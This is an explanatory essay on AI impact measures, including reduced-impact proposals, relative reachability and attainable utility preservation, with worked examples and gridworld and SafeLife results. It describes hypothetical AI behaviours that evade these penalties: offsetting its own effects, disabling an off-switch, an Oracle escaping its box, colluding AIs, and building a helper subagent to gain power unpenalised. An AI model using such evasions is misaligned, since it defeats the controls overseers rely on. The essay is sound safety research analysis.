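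Reversing the sign of the measure doesn't make it a bound on impact, because the forgotten Londoner's life still mattered to the Londoner. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI no back channels* pointed out a worse problem. An AI could run amok for 49 years, then spend the fiftieth putting everything back as it would have been without the AI. The state of the world at year 50 might then show no trace of what people had suffered. In the 2012 discussion, Armstrong proposed penalizing the largest deviation at any moment, so the AI would still be penalized for what it did before restoring everything.

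The last approach ignores which worlds are which and compares only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their averages, spreads and peaks. This can't give a bound either, because a coin flip between two flourishing futures has the same shape as a coin flip between two dead ones. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, does compare the probabilities of the same worlds, but it becomes infinite when something possible under one distribution has zero probability under the other. The AI is certain to turn on given X and cannot turn on given ¬X, so the divergence over full descriptions of the world is infinite whatever the AI does.

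### Letting one effect through

A cure for cancer gets a high score under any valid bound, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to allow a chosen effect. The obvious way is to start with a very high weight μ on the impact penalty and lower it until the AI does something. They consider this unsafe because there might be no range of μ where the AI is both useful and safe. Even if there is one, the designers might lower μ a million times with no result, then skip past that range into the dangerous one on the next step.

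They prefer to exempt a specific result. Armstrong's Oracle design exempts the content of a message, and the same method works for outcomes. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one instead. At the end of the year, the owners announce whether their stock beat all the others. Without the AI, their stock wins one time in a thousand. The AI can make a win far more likely, but it has to keep the world in which its own pick wins similar to the world in which a random pick wins. This limits the method to results that luck could plausibly have produced, so it couldn't be used to get a working cancer treatment, which a random device would never print.

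One proposal for achieving bigger effects is to split the job between two AIs. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a correctly aimed laser could deflect it. One AI, Alice, supplies the x-coordinate, and another, Bob, the y-coordinate. Alice's objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway for lack of a y-coordinate, so giving the right x-coordinate changes almost nothing and her penalty is low. Bob's objective likewise counts only worlds in which Alice is off. In reality both are almost certainly on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

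The construction is clever, but its low-impact guarantee covers only worlds that almost never occur. When both AIs are running, nothing bounds what they do together. They are supposed to be safe because neither has a reason to do harm in a world it doesn't care about. Armstrong and Levinstein note that this argument already fails for robots that can see each other, since each would have to explain away the other's presence. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), questioned the example itself. A system that only does mathematics can solve the problem safely if engineers have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, but if the AI has to work out the physics itself, "the correct x-coordinate" could be one that affects the world through a mechanism nobody intended.

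### Measures that name no variables

Some measures avoid the list of questions by directly measuring the link between the AI and the world. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, suggested a set of safeguards for an AI with one limited task, including a penalty on the mutual information between the AI and distant parts of the world, such as an asteroid, the Earth's core or a patch of ground on the other side of the planet. The mutual information of X and Y is the number of bits you learn about Y from knowing X, and it is zero when the two are independent. If an AI strips asteroids for metal, anyone who knew the AI's internal state could work out the state of the asteroids. A related safeguard hides from the AI which distant objects count, so that it has to leave all of them alone.

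This measure would detect an AI grabbing resources on a large scale, so it limits expansion. It doesn't bound harm, because it would miss a plague that killed everyone but left the asteroid and the core as they were.

Shared information can also overstate or understate influence. An AI with a good telescope shares a lot of information with an asteroid it has never touched. An AI can also control something completely while sharing no information with it. Suppose the AI chooses a bit X, Z is a fair coin flip, and a machine on the asteroid switches on when exactly one of them is 1. For either value of Z, X determines whether the machine is on. But someone who sees only X learns nothing about the machine, because it is equally likely to be on or off whichever value the AI chooses.

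Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, define a measure that gets both of these cases right. They draw causes and effects as a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y, and they think of each arrow as a wire. To find an arrow's strength, they imagine cutting the wire and feeding the loose end with random signals that have the same overall frequencies as X but no connection to it. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution P and the distribution after the cut:

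strength = D(P ‖ P_cut) = Σ P × log(P / P_cut).

The telescope creates no causal arrow from the AI to the asteroid, so it adds nothing to the AI's measured influence. In the scrambled machine, cutting the AI's wire breaks the exact relation between X, Z and the machine. If X is 0 half the time, the measured strength is one bit.

For impact measures, though, the second result has a drawback. Christiano's imagined hurricane has the same structure as the scrambled machine, since it occurs when an odd number of many small events come out "yes". If each event is a fair coin flip, the arrow from each one to the hurricane has a strength of one full bit, even if the event is a sneeze that leaves the hurricane's probability unchanged. Causal strength therefore detects the machine's hidden control, which mutual information misses, but it also brings back the false alarm about the sneeze.

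An AI that always does the same thing causes a bigger problem. Janzing and colleagues explain cutting an arrow with the example of a vaccine, where X is a patient's decision to have it. Cutting the arrow from X to infection amounts to handing out the same number of doses at random. If every patient has the vaccine, random handouts change nothing, and the arrow's strength is zero however many lives the vaccine saves. In the same way, if an AI is certain to release a plague, replacing its decision with a random draw from its usual decisions yields the same decision, so the strength is zero even though everybody dies. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that Janzing and colleagues never intended the strength of an arrow to measure how much a cause contributes to its effect, so this isn't a mistake in their work.

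A designer could instead measure the information between the world and the AI's on/off switch. But if the AI is off only one time in a thousand, that information cannot exceed about 0.011 bits, whatever the AI does when it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing the future given that the AI is on (X) with the future given that it is off (¬X), so it doesn't matter how rare ¬X is. Treating on and off as equally likely in the calculation would also work. Either way, the designer still has to choose which variables to compare.

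### Effects that nobody could foresee

A measure that compares probabilities counts only the effects that the AI can predict, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein intend. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, chooses one candidate over another, and that vote decides the election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think making the breakfast should count as high impact, since many other small things could have swung the result. They welcome the AI's ignorance because it helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones.

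Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Krakovna two examples of changes to the weather. In one, a butterfly flaps its wings and changes all the weather on Earth a year later, which probably shouldn't count as a side effect. In the other, an AI deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city, which should count as one. Filan asked what distinguishes the two, apart from people caring more about the second.

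Probabilities distinguish the butterfly from an AI that aims the hurricane. When the hurricane is equally likely to hit any of 100 stretches of coast, the butterfly scores zero, just as the sneeze did. If the AI aims the hurricane at the city, the city's chance of being hit rises from 1% to 100%, so the distance is 0.99. This calculation requires no information about human values. Aiming the hurricane at an empty stretch of coast would also score 0.99, but an upper bound can overestimate impact and still be valid.

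Yudkowsky worried that counting only foreseeable effects might permit an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. He thought this confused the AI's picture of the world with the world itself. Suppose the poison will kill about 100 people at random in a country of ten million. Each person's risk of death rises by one in 100,000. A measure based on the largest change in any one person's risk would give the plan a score of 0.00001.

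But the AI does foresee that about 100 people will die. Suppose that without the poison, it expects 10,000 deaths in the country that week, with a standard deviation of 100. The distance between the bell curves for total deaths with and without the poison depends on how many deaths the poison adds.

| Extra deaths | Distance for total deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

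Measuring an aggregate therefore addresses the objection when the poison kills many people. It works less well when few people would die, since a limit of 0.01 would still let the AI kill two people. A limit tight enough to protect one person would also stop the AI from saving one, because preventing a death changes the curve as much as causing one.

Someone also has to think of the right aggregate to measure. A poison that made people infertile without killing anyone would leave that week's deaths unchanged, and one that damaged their memories might never affect the death figures. One could instead measure the distance over everyone's fates jointly. That distance is at least as large as the distance for any total computed from those fates, so it would detect all these poisons without anyone having to name them. But a joint description of what happens to ten million people is so detailed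 that almost anything noticeable the AI did would push the score toward 1.

Part of Yudkowsky's complaint applies whichever variables are chosen, because the theorem bounds the expected loss according to the AI's own probabilities. If the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that a chemical will kill a million people, the distance is about 0.1, which reflects its doubt. If it is wrongly confident that the chemical is harmless, the distance is near zero and people die. An AI that knew human values perfectly could kill people through the same mistake, so this problem isn't specific to impact measures. A weakness that is specific to them is that the penalty depends on the AI's forecasts, so an AI that can rewrite its own forecasting could lower the penalty by changing its forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions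 shared the commitment, but they don't find it fully reassuring.

### Keeping the score low by doing more

An AI can also lower its score by acting to cancel its own effects, which researchers call offsetting. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI cures cancer, which lowers the world's death rate, and then kills enough people to bring the rate back up. On AXRP, Krakovna describes a milder test case in which an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Once the agent has collected the reward, it has an incentive to put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

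The bound holds in the vase case because the world ends up as it would have been without the agent, so nothing people care about has changed. The only loss is that the agent was no use. In the cancer case, whether the bound holds depends on which variables are on the list. If the list contains only the total number of deaths, the bound fails, because people care whether someone dies of cancer or is murdered by a machine, and the total counts both the same way. If the list also records who died and how, the killings raise the score and the bound holds.

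Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with noticing that two AIs can cause a catastrophe while each scores near zero. Suppose two AIs share a task that will poison a lake, and either would finish it alone if the other stopped. Each compares the world in which it acts with the world in which it doesn't. The other AI poisons the lake in both, so each scores zero. But the distance between the world in which both act and the world in which neither does is 1.

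The inequality M(a) ≥ V(a) still holds, because V also compares an action with the null action, and neither AI alone makes any difference to the lake. But safety is lost, because two low scores no longer imply that little has happened. Janzing and colleagues likewise warn that a set of arrows can be strong even when each arrow in it has zero strength. For example, if three identical AIs vote on whether to open a valve and the majority decides, replacing any one vote with a random one does not change the outcome.

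This can happen even when a laboratory builds only one AI at a time. If the signal in Armstrong and Levinstein's wire fails, the engineers will probably try again, so the "no AI" world will contain a copy of the same AI. An AI could also build a backup that would carry out the plan if the original stopped. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch. They say people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before the idea is safe.

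In his first comment on Armstrong's 2012 post, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back to the path it would have followed without the AI. He thought that giving an AI a huge penalty to minimize would lead it to exert a great deal of power.

Christiano replied that he shared the pessimism but thought this criticism failed. The task score lies between 0 and 1, and the AI can always do nothing at almost no penalty, so it will never choose a plan whose expected penalty is above 1. The designers therefore need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for nanotechnology and smaller than the task score for some useful plans. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky would be right if none of the variables registered the nanotechnology and if the penalty averaged deviations.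 If the penalty were instead the largest deviation at any moment, he expected that an AI that could trace its butterfly effects would simply do nothing.

Yudkowsky then gave an example in which an Oracle answers "yes" to a mathematical question, and seeing the answer makes you sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The Oracle foresees this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano answered with a design in which the penalty covers only the next hour outside the box. The operators destroy the computer after thirty minutes, keep only its answer, and read it once the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked whether the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer provided all the safety in this design, and the impact measure none. Christiano said that the measure formalized "stay in the box", and that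 he had argued at such length only to show that butterfly effects don't defeat the proposal. He remained very sceptical that anyone could stop the AI from choosing a malicious answer.

Christiano's argument about nanotechnology is the more convincing one, provided that the variables include its effects. Unpredictable effects on the weather don't change the probabilities, so an AI that compares probabilities has nothing to cancel. Predictable effects can change them, which may give the AI something to cancel. In the Florida case, the bound still holds because Florida would have been destroyed without the Oracle too. If the Oracle does nothing instead, only its usefulness is lost.

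The nanotechnology is harder to judge if the variables miss it. Yudkowsky's *Low impact* describes an AI that uses nanomachines to paint cars in its first task and has them quietly set up a weather-control system, so that its actions in the second task won't disturb the weather. Every variable on the list might take the value it would have taken anyway. People would have the same weather, and the bound could hold as long as the AI kept to its plan. But a machine would control the atmosphere, and a measure that compares only what happens would not count what that machine could do if its plans changed.

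## Measuring changes in what can be achieved

In 2018 and 2019, two groups of researchers proposed measures that score an action by how much it changes what an agent could later achieve, whether or not the agent ever does it. These measures would count an unused power, such as secret control of the weather.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on one of these measures, argues that an event is a big deal to someone when it changes how well they can get what they want, so impact isn't a property of the world's state. Losing your keys can ruin your day even though it moves almost nothing, and rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would matter to no one despite moving an enormous number of particles. A $20,000 bonus feels just as important to someone who has never heard of atoms as it does to a physicist. Turner adds that some events, like losing all one's resources, would be a big deal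 to almost any agent, including aliens.

This is convincing as an account of what people mean by "a big deal". It doesn't rule out using a measure of world states to bound impact, because a bound may be too high, and the unreachable stars would only cause a false alarm. A measure of abilities is promising because it could avoid saturation. A sneeze soon changes the path of every molecule in the air, but you can still catch a train or bake bread about as well as before. The measure might therefore stay low for harmless actions, even when the AI computing it knows all about chaos.

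### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe abilities in terms of the states an agent can get to. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor no greater than 1, and the maximum runs over everything the agent could try. If the agent is already at y, the reachability is 1. If it can never get there, the reachability is 0.

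The impact of being in state s, compared with a baseline state s′, is the average loss of reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states x. Gains in reachability count as zero. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus βd, where β sets how heavily impact counts.

A robot in a room with a vase is an example small enough to work through by hand. The robot is on the left or the right, and the vase is whole or broken, so there are four states. In one step the robot can change sides or smash the vase, and nobody can mend a broken vase. The robot starts on the left with the vase whole, the baseline is to stay there, and γ is 0.9.

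| State to reach | After doing nothing | After crossing | After smashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, whole | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, whole | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Right, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Crossing the room loses 0.1 in the first row and 0.09 in the third, for an average of 0.19/4, or 0.0475. Smashing the vase loses 1 and 0.9, for an average of 0.475, ten times as much. With γ set to 1, the average loss would be 0 for crossing, because the robot can always go back, and 0.5 for smashing.

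Older methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. They treated breaking one vase as just as bad as breaking a hundred, since either makes return impossible. Relative reachability gives breaking a hundred a higher score, but the difference is smaller than one might hope. Suppose there are a hundred vases, each whole or broken, and γ equals 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable and scores 0.5. Breaking all hundred scores just under 1, so the first vase adds more to the score than the other ninety-nine together.

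### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each one a reward function, which needn't have anything to do with the agent's task. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(a) be the most reward the agent can expect to collect if it takes action a now and from then on pursues goal i as well as it can. This is the goal's attainable utility. With ∅ for the null action,

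Penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|.

Reward functions have no natural units, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale, such as the total attainable utility after doing nothing, Σ Qᵢ(∅). The agent then maximizes

task reward − λ × Penalty(a) / Scale.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals: clean floors, finished widgets and stacked pallets. The numbers below are invented. The scale is 10 + 8 + 2 = 20.

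| Action | Floors | Widgets | Pallets | Penalty / Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Walk round the widget press | 9.8 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.015 |
| Drive through the press | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Take over every machine | 20 | 24 | 6 | 1.5 |

Suppose λ is 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, and the task reward is 1 for taking the shortcut through the press and 0.95 for going the longer way round. After subtracting the penalty, the longer way scores 0.94 and the shortcut 0.77. The penalty for taking over every machine is 1.005, which is more than the full task reward.

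The last row shows why the formula uses absolute values, which penalize gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability penalizes only losses. Suppose an agent expects its operators to switch it off. If it did nothing, it could achieve none of its goals afterward, so disabling the off-switch would greatly increase its ability. A penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain, but a penalty on changes in both directions would be large. The same reasoning applies to the secret weather-control system.

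Both groups had to choose a baseline and came to prefer *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removes the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, because once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe. But comparing single steps misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch, its only auxiliary goal gives one unit for every step it stays on, and γ is 0.996. If it disables the switch now, it can collect 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 units. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and collect 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing. The remedy is to simulate several more steps of doing nothing after each option and compare the results.

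Krakovna later turned against the stepwise baseline. On AXRP she describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. With the door open, the default future includes wind blowing through the house and knocking things over. Closing the door would prevent this, but under the stepwise baseline, closing it counts as another deviation from the default. She now thinks undoing one's own side effects is often right, and that none of the existing baselines is satisfactory.

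### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the scores over 20 runs. The scores were on a scale from 0, the behaviour they wanted to prevent, to 1, the best behaviour.

In one room, a box blocked the way to the goal. The shortest path pushed it into a corner, where it would stay permanently, and a slightly longer path pushed it to the side. An agent with no penalty scored 0. An agent penalized for being unable to return to the baseline also scored 0, because either push left it on the wrong side of the box to return. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

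The two conveyor-belt rooms tested whether the penalty itself might cause harm. In the first, the belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to touch the sushi. With either measure and the starting state as the baseline, the score fell to 0. The agent took the sushi away because eating it would have been an irreversible change. The second room was the test with the rescued vase. The agent scored 0.98 without a penalty, but 0 with discounted relative reachability and a baseline of never having acted, because it put the vase back. The stepwise baseline avoided both faults.

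Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds of their own, some adapted from earlier work. They made each auxiliary goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and used 30 such goals by default.

| What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Bump into a pacing human | fails | passes | passes |
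| Disable its off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Put a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes |
| Stop a pallet on its way to a human | passes | passes | passes |

The agent that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with an exact model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test, as did a version that counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and absolute values, so the table is stronger evidence about those two choices than about the difference between states and goals.

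More surprisingly, five random goals were enough in the crate world. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, the researchers would have had to draw an enormous number of goals to find one resembling "don't trap the crate". They concluded that these abilities are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal usually damages many others.

### SafeLife and later work

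These worlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Patterns can grow chaotically, and the agent can disrupt some of them just by walking past. They wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large.

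Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tried this with a single auxiliary goal. An agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could increase that number from any position, then 3.9 million steps learning its real task with the penalty applied. The side-effect score measured how much the agent had disturbed the green cells on the grid, which the task reward ignored.

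| Task | Side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns among random growth | 39% | 11% higher |

This is impressive for one meaningless auxiliary goal, but the results were uneven. When the researchers varied the settings on the first task, their default settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%, and outcomes depended a good deal on which levels the computer generated. The researchers also tested most agents on the levels used to train them.

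A cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the start, protected the green cells better in two of the three tasks without random growth. In the task with random growth, it usually left the agent wandering and earning nothing. This is a small-scale example of saturation, in which a count of changes stops being useful because the world keeps changing by itself. A measure of ability still works under those conditions.

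Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one, which fits badly with the theory. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli couldn't say why. They also suspected that the penalty was helping the agent to learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards but isn't the purpose of an impact measure. Until someone explains these results, SafeLife shows that the method can reduce side effects in a chaotic world, but not that it does so by preserving abilities in general.

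Few harder tests followed. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, and in 2021 Krakovna still knew of no impact measure that had been tried in a more complex environment. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes these measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the whole state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of their environment, as one component of a mathematical proposal for AI systems that accept correction.

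For agents built on language models, researchers have mostly used other methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that replace real tools with simulated ones, so that a risky action does no damage, and a guard that blocks actions that would be hard to reverse. This approach still uses the idea of reversibility, but it doesn't sum over everything the agent could achieve.

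### Averages and maximums

Both measures, as their designers used them, average over many goals, so neither is an upper bound on the damage to any particular goal. The average can stay small even if one goal is ruined.

Suppose there are a thousand auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 1 if the agent does nothing. An action that makes one goal impossible and leaves the rest unchanged has an average change of 1/1,000, or 0.001. An errand that drains a little of the agent's battery, and so lowers the attainable utility of every goal by 0.2%, has an average change of 0.002. Any limit on the average change that permits the errand therefore also permits the action that makes one goal impossible.

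An average does give a weak bound. With N goals, no single goal in the set can change by more than N times the average. To guarantee that none of the thousand goals loses more than 1%, the designer would have to limit the average to 0.00001, and the errand would need to be 200 times milder. The guarantee also covers only goals in the set. In an early version, Turner included every goal that a computer program can express, and gave a goal whose shortest program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ. That set includes human values if a program can express them. But if describing them takes even 1,000 bits, the bound on what happens to them is 2^1,000 times the penalty, which is too large to be useful.

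Turner's defence is that abilities are correlated. Most goals require energy, working equipment and an agent that is still running, so a big loss in the ability to achieve one goal should show up in many others. This is plausible for some disasters, especially those that begin with an AI acquiring a great deal of power. It is less plausible for losses that matter only to people. For example, a drug that dulled everyone's capacity for affection would hardly affect a machine's ability to stack pallets. A correlation also describes only what usually happens, and a capable planner will tend to find the exceptions because they carry no penalty.

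Replacing the average with a maximum repairs the bound. If the score is the largest change in attainable utility over all goals that assign each state a reward between 0 and 1, then no such goal's attainable utility can change by more than the score, whatever people turn out to want. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove that if the agent can certainly get from either of two states to the other within k steps, no such goal's attainable utility differs between them by more than 1 − γᵏ times the highest utility possible for any of these goals, where γ is the discount factor.

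With γ at 0.99, the limit is 1% for a change that the agent can reverse in one step, 9.6% for one that takes ten steps to reverse, and 63% for one that takes a hundred. These limits hold because the agent can return to the old state and then achieve whatever it could have achieved from there, so it loses only the reward it might have collected during the k steps it takes to return.

An irreversible change can get the top score of 100%, however small it is. Lighting a lamp for an hour slightly shortens its remaining life, and one possible goal can be met only if the lamp keeps its full life. That goal is fully attainable if the agent does nothing and impossible once it switches on the lamp. Almost everything an agent does in the real world leaves some permanent trace, if only a little wear on its own motors, so almost every action gets the top score. Total variation distance failed because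 it saturates in the same way. Here the saturation occurs because the set of all goals includes some that concern only that lamp. Excluding such goals would fix this, but someone would have to decide which goals are silly.

### The agent's ability and people's ability

Even the maximum bounds changes in what the *agent* could achieve, while Yudkowsky's hope concerned what happens to people. If an AI locked everyone out of their homes and kept the keys, it could open every door again in a moment. Its impact would therefore be zero under undiscounted relative reachability, even though the residents couldn't get in.

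The designers of these measures expect people to correct an agent's objective after seeing it do something they dislike, so the agent must still be capable of doing the right thing. An agent that locked the factory's doors can open them once told to, but one that broke the equipment can't make up for it. The measures are therefore meant to limit the damage that remains after correction. This works only if people notice the problem and the agent accepts the correction. The absolute value in attainable utility preservation was supposed to help with acceptance by penalizing resistance to shutdown. Still, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method, a later relative of relative reachability, protect the agent's own future options.

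Armstrong found a way to exploit this gap. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, he describes a robot in a long corridor that earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end. Stepping into any of the teleporters along the corridor would make the robot enormously powerful. To discourage this, its designers add one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot could achieve that goal better if it were nearer a teleporter, so the penalty keeps it at its original distance. If a teleporter is two moves away, the jump takes a third, and γ is 0.9, the robot's attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The robot zigzags down the corridor to keep this value constant, so the measure seems to work.

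Suppose the robot also has spare parts, which it uses to build a second robot programmed to pursue the blue button. Throughout the building, the first robot could still walk to the teleporter in two moves, so its attainable utility stays at 0.73 and it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing from then on. With a stepwise baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is |Q(∅) − Q(∅)|, which is zero however much the world changes. The second robot can therefore walk into a teleporter, gain any amount of power and press the blue button without adding to the first robot's penalty.

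The trick works because the penalty measures only what the first robot could achieve, which has not increased. Fixing this by adding the helper's abilities to the sum would require a definition of a helper. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong points out that the robot could get a similar result by setting a boulder rolling toward the button, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve.

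Other baselines restrain the helper more. If the penalty compares the present with a world in which the robot never acted, the helper has to keep the robot's own attainable utilities near their original values. It can do this by promising to assist or obstruct the robot by just the right amount if the robot ever pursues an auxiliary goal, which it never will. Simulating some steps of inaction after each action also restrains the helper, because the simulation then includes what the helper does. But if the simulated robot does something other than stand still, the helper can tell the simulation from reality and behave well only in the simulation.

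Armstrong finds that helpers let an agent become stronger, but not weaker, than the penalty was meant to allow. This undermines attainable utility preservation, which was supposed to limit power, more than relative reachability, which was supposed to stop an agent from giving up its options. He also shows that an agent can get around the penalty without a helper. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that disables its ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without ever becoming able to press it. The penalty then limits only what the agent does, rather than what it has the power to do, and a list of variables like Armstrong and Levinstein's would have provided that much.

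The objection requires only that the agent can build or launch another one. Its weakness is that Armstrong worked it out for only one or two auxiliary goals. With thousands of goals, a helper would have to balance the agent's abilities on all of them at once, and Armstrong argues only informally that a clever enough agent could manage this. But the agent only has to find a helper that brings the penalty below what it would incur by doing the job itself, even if some penalty remains. A commenter on his earlier post, who was then writing a defence of attainable utility, called the problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement", and nobody seems to have solved it.

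### Where values come in

The designers of these measures made several choices that depend on what people care about, even though random auxiliary goals made the measures look value-agnostic. Turner and colleagues said that their agents avoided side effects without being told what a side effect was.

The penalty depends partly on how the designer describes the world. If the robot's list of states doesn't record whether the vase is whole, smashing it adds no penalty. If the list records the position of every air molecule, the robot can never return to an earlier state after its first step. Krakovna told AXRP that she would want the description to be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to people. This is the condition under which coarse-graining loses nothing, and nobody can check it without knowing what matters to people. In a gridworld, the designer has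 already met it by including only the agent, the walls, the belt and the vase. Krakovna hoped that a household robot trained on tasks that people set would learn suitable features on its own, in which case the information about values would come from the training.

The auxiliary goals bring in more human judgment, even when they are chosen at random, because they still have to come from some collection. A random reward over gridworld states, for example, is a reward over things that a person thought worth including in the gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) think that a measure has to separate good effects from bad ones to be of much use, and that the auxiliary goals are the place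 to do it. They add that specifying these goals well enough brings back the original problem of writing down a reward. A more recent design, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025), penalizes only negative effects, so it has to estimate which effects are negative.

The null action can be dangerous, even though it looks like the most innocent of the three choices. In a gridworld it means standing still, but for the self-driving car on a bend it means a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee all over the seats. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "keep following the road" as a better default, but choosing it requires some idea of what a safe drive is. Lindner and colleagues note that going back to the moment the agent started doesn't always help, since it may have taken over from a human driver with the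 car already moving. They suggest that experts could design a safe default for each task, which would be slow and sometimes impossible.

The experiments also let in information about values through tuning. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each gridworld. They kept the one that scored highest on a performance measure that the agent never saw, which represented the designers' true preferences. This was a fair test of what each penalty could do at its best, but a designer who wants to use the penalty *instead of* writing down those preferences has no such score to tune it by. Turner and colleagues ran a stricter test in SafeLife. They tuned their settings on one task and reused them on the other three, where the penalty removed between a quarter and three fifths of the side effects.

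Krakovna agrees with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that a useful impact measure probably can't be value-agnostic, and she doesn't think it has to be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, so value judgements enter through what the overseers choose to score.

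## Would aliens arrive at the same measure?

Yudkowsky knew that the first simple measures fail, but he still suspected that a safe one could do without information about human values. His reason was that he could easily imagine aliens with "nonhuman decision systems" working on the same problem and coming up with a measure that humans would also regard as safe. He called this an intuition pump, a story meant to bring out an intuition rather than prove anything. The intuition is that noticing big effects in general doesn't require knowing what anyone in particular wants.

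Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. The aliens would find an impact measure that is safe and useful for them.
2. Its definition wouldn't depend on their particular values.
3. It would register any large change to the things humans care about.

If all three are true, someone who knows nothing about humans could write down a measure that protects them. The second premise matters because aliens who hated to see their young die might write that into their measure. It might then protect human children too, but only because the aliens happen to share one of our values. For the argument to work, the measure must also be useful to humans, and one that permits everything the aliens want done but nothing we want done would not be.

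The argument is partly right, because any aliens with probability theory could prove that total variation distance bounds the change in our utility as well as theirs. But the distance would saturate for them, as it does for us, when measured over full descriptions of the world. To get a useful measure, they would have to ignore some differences between outcomes, and whether that measure protected us would depend on which ones.

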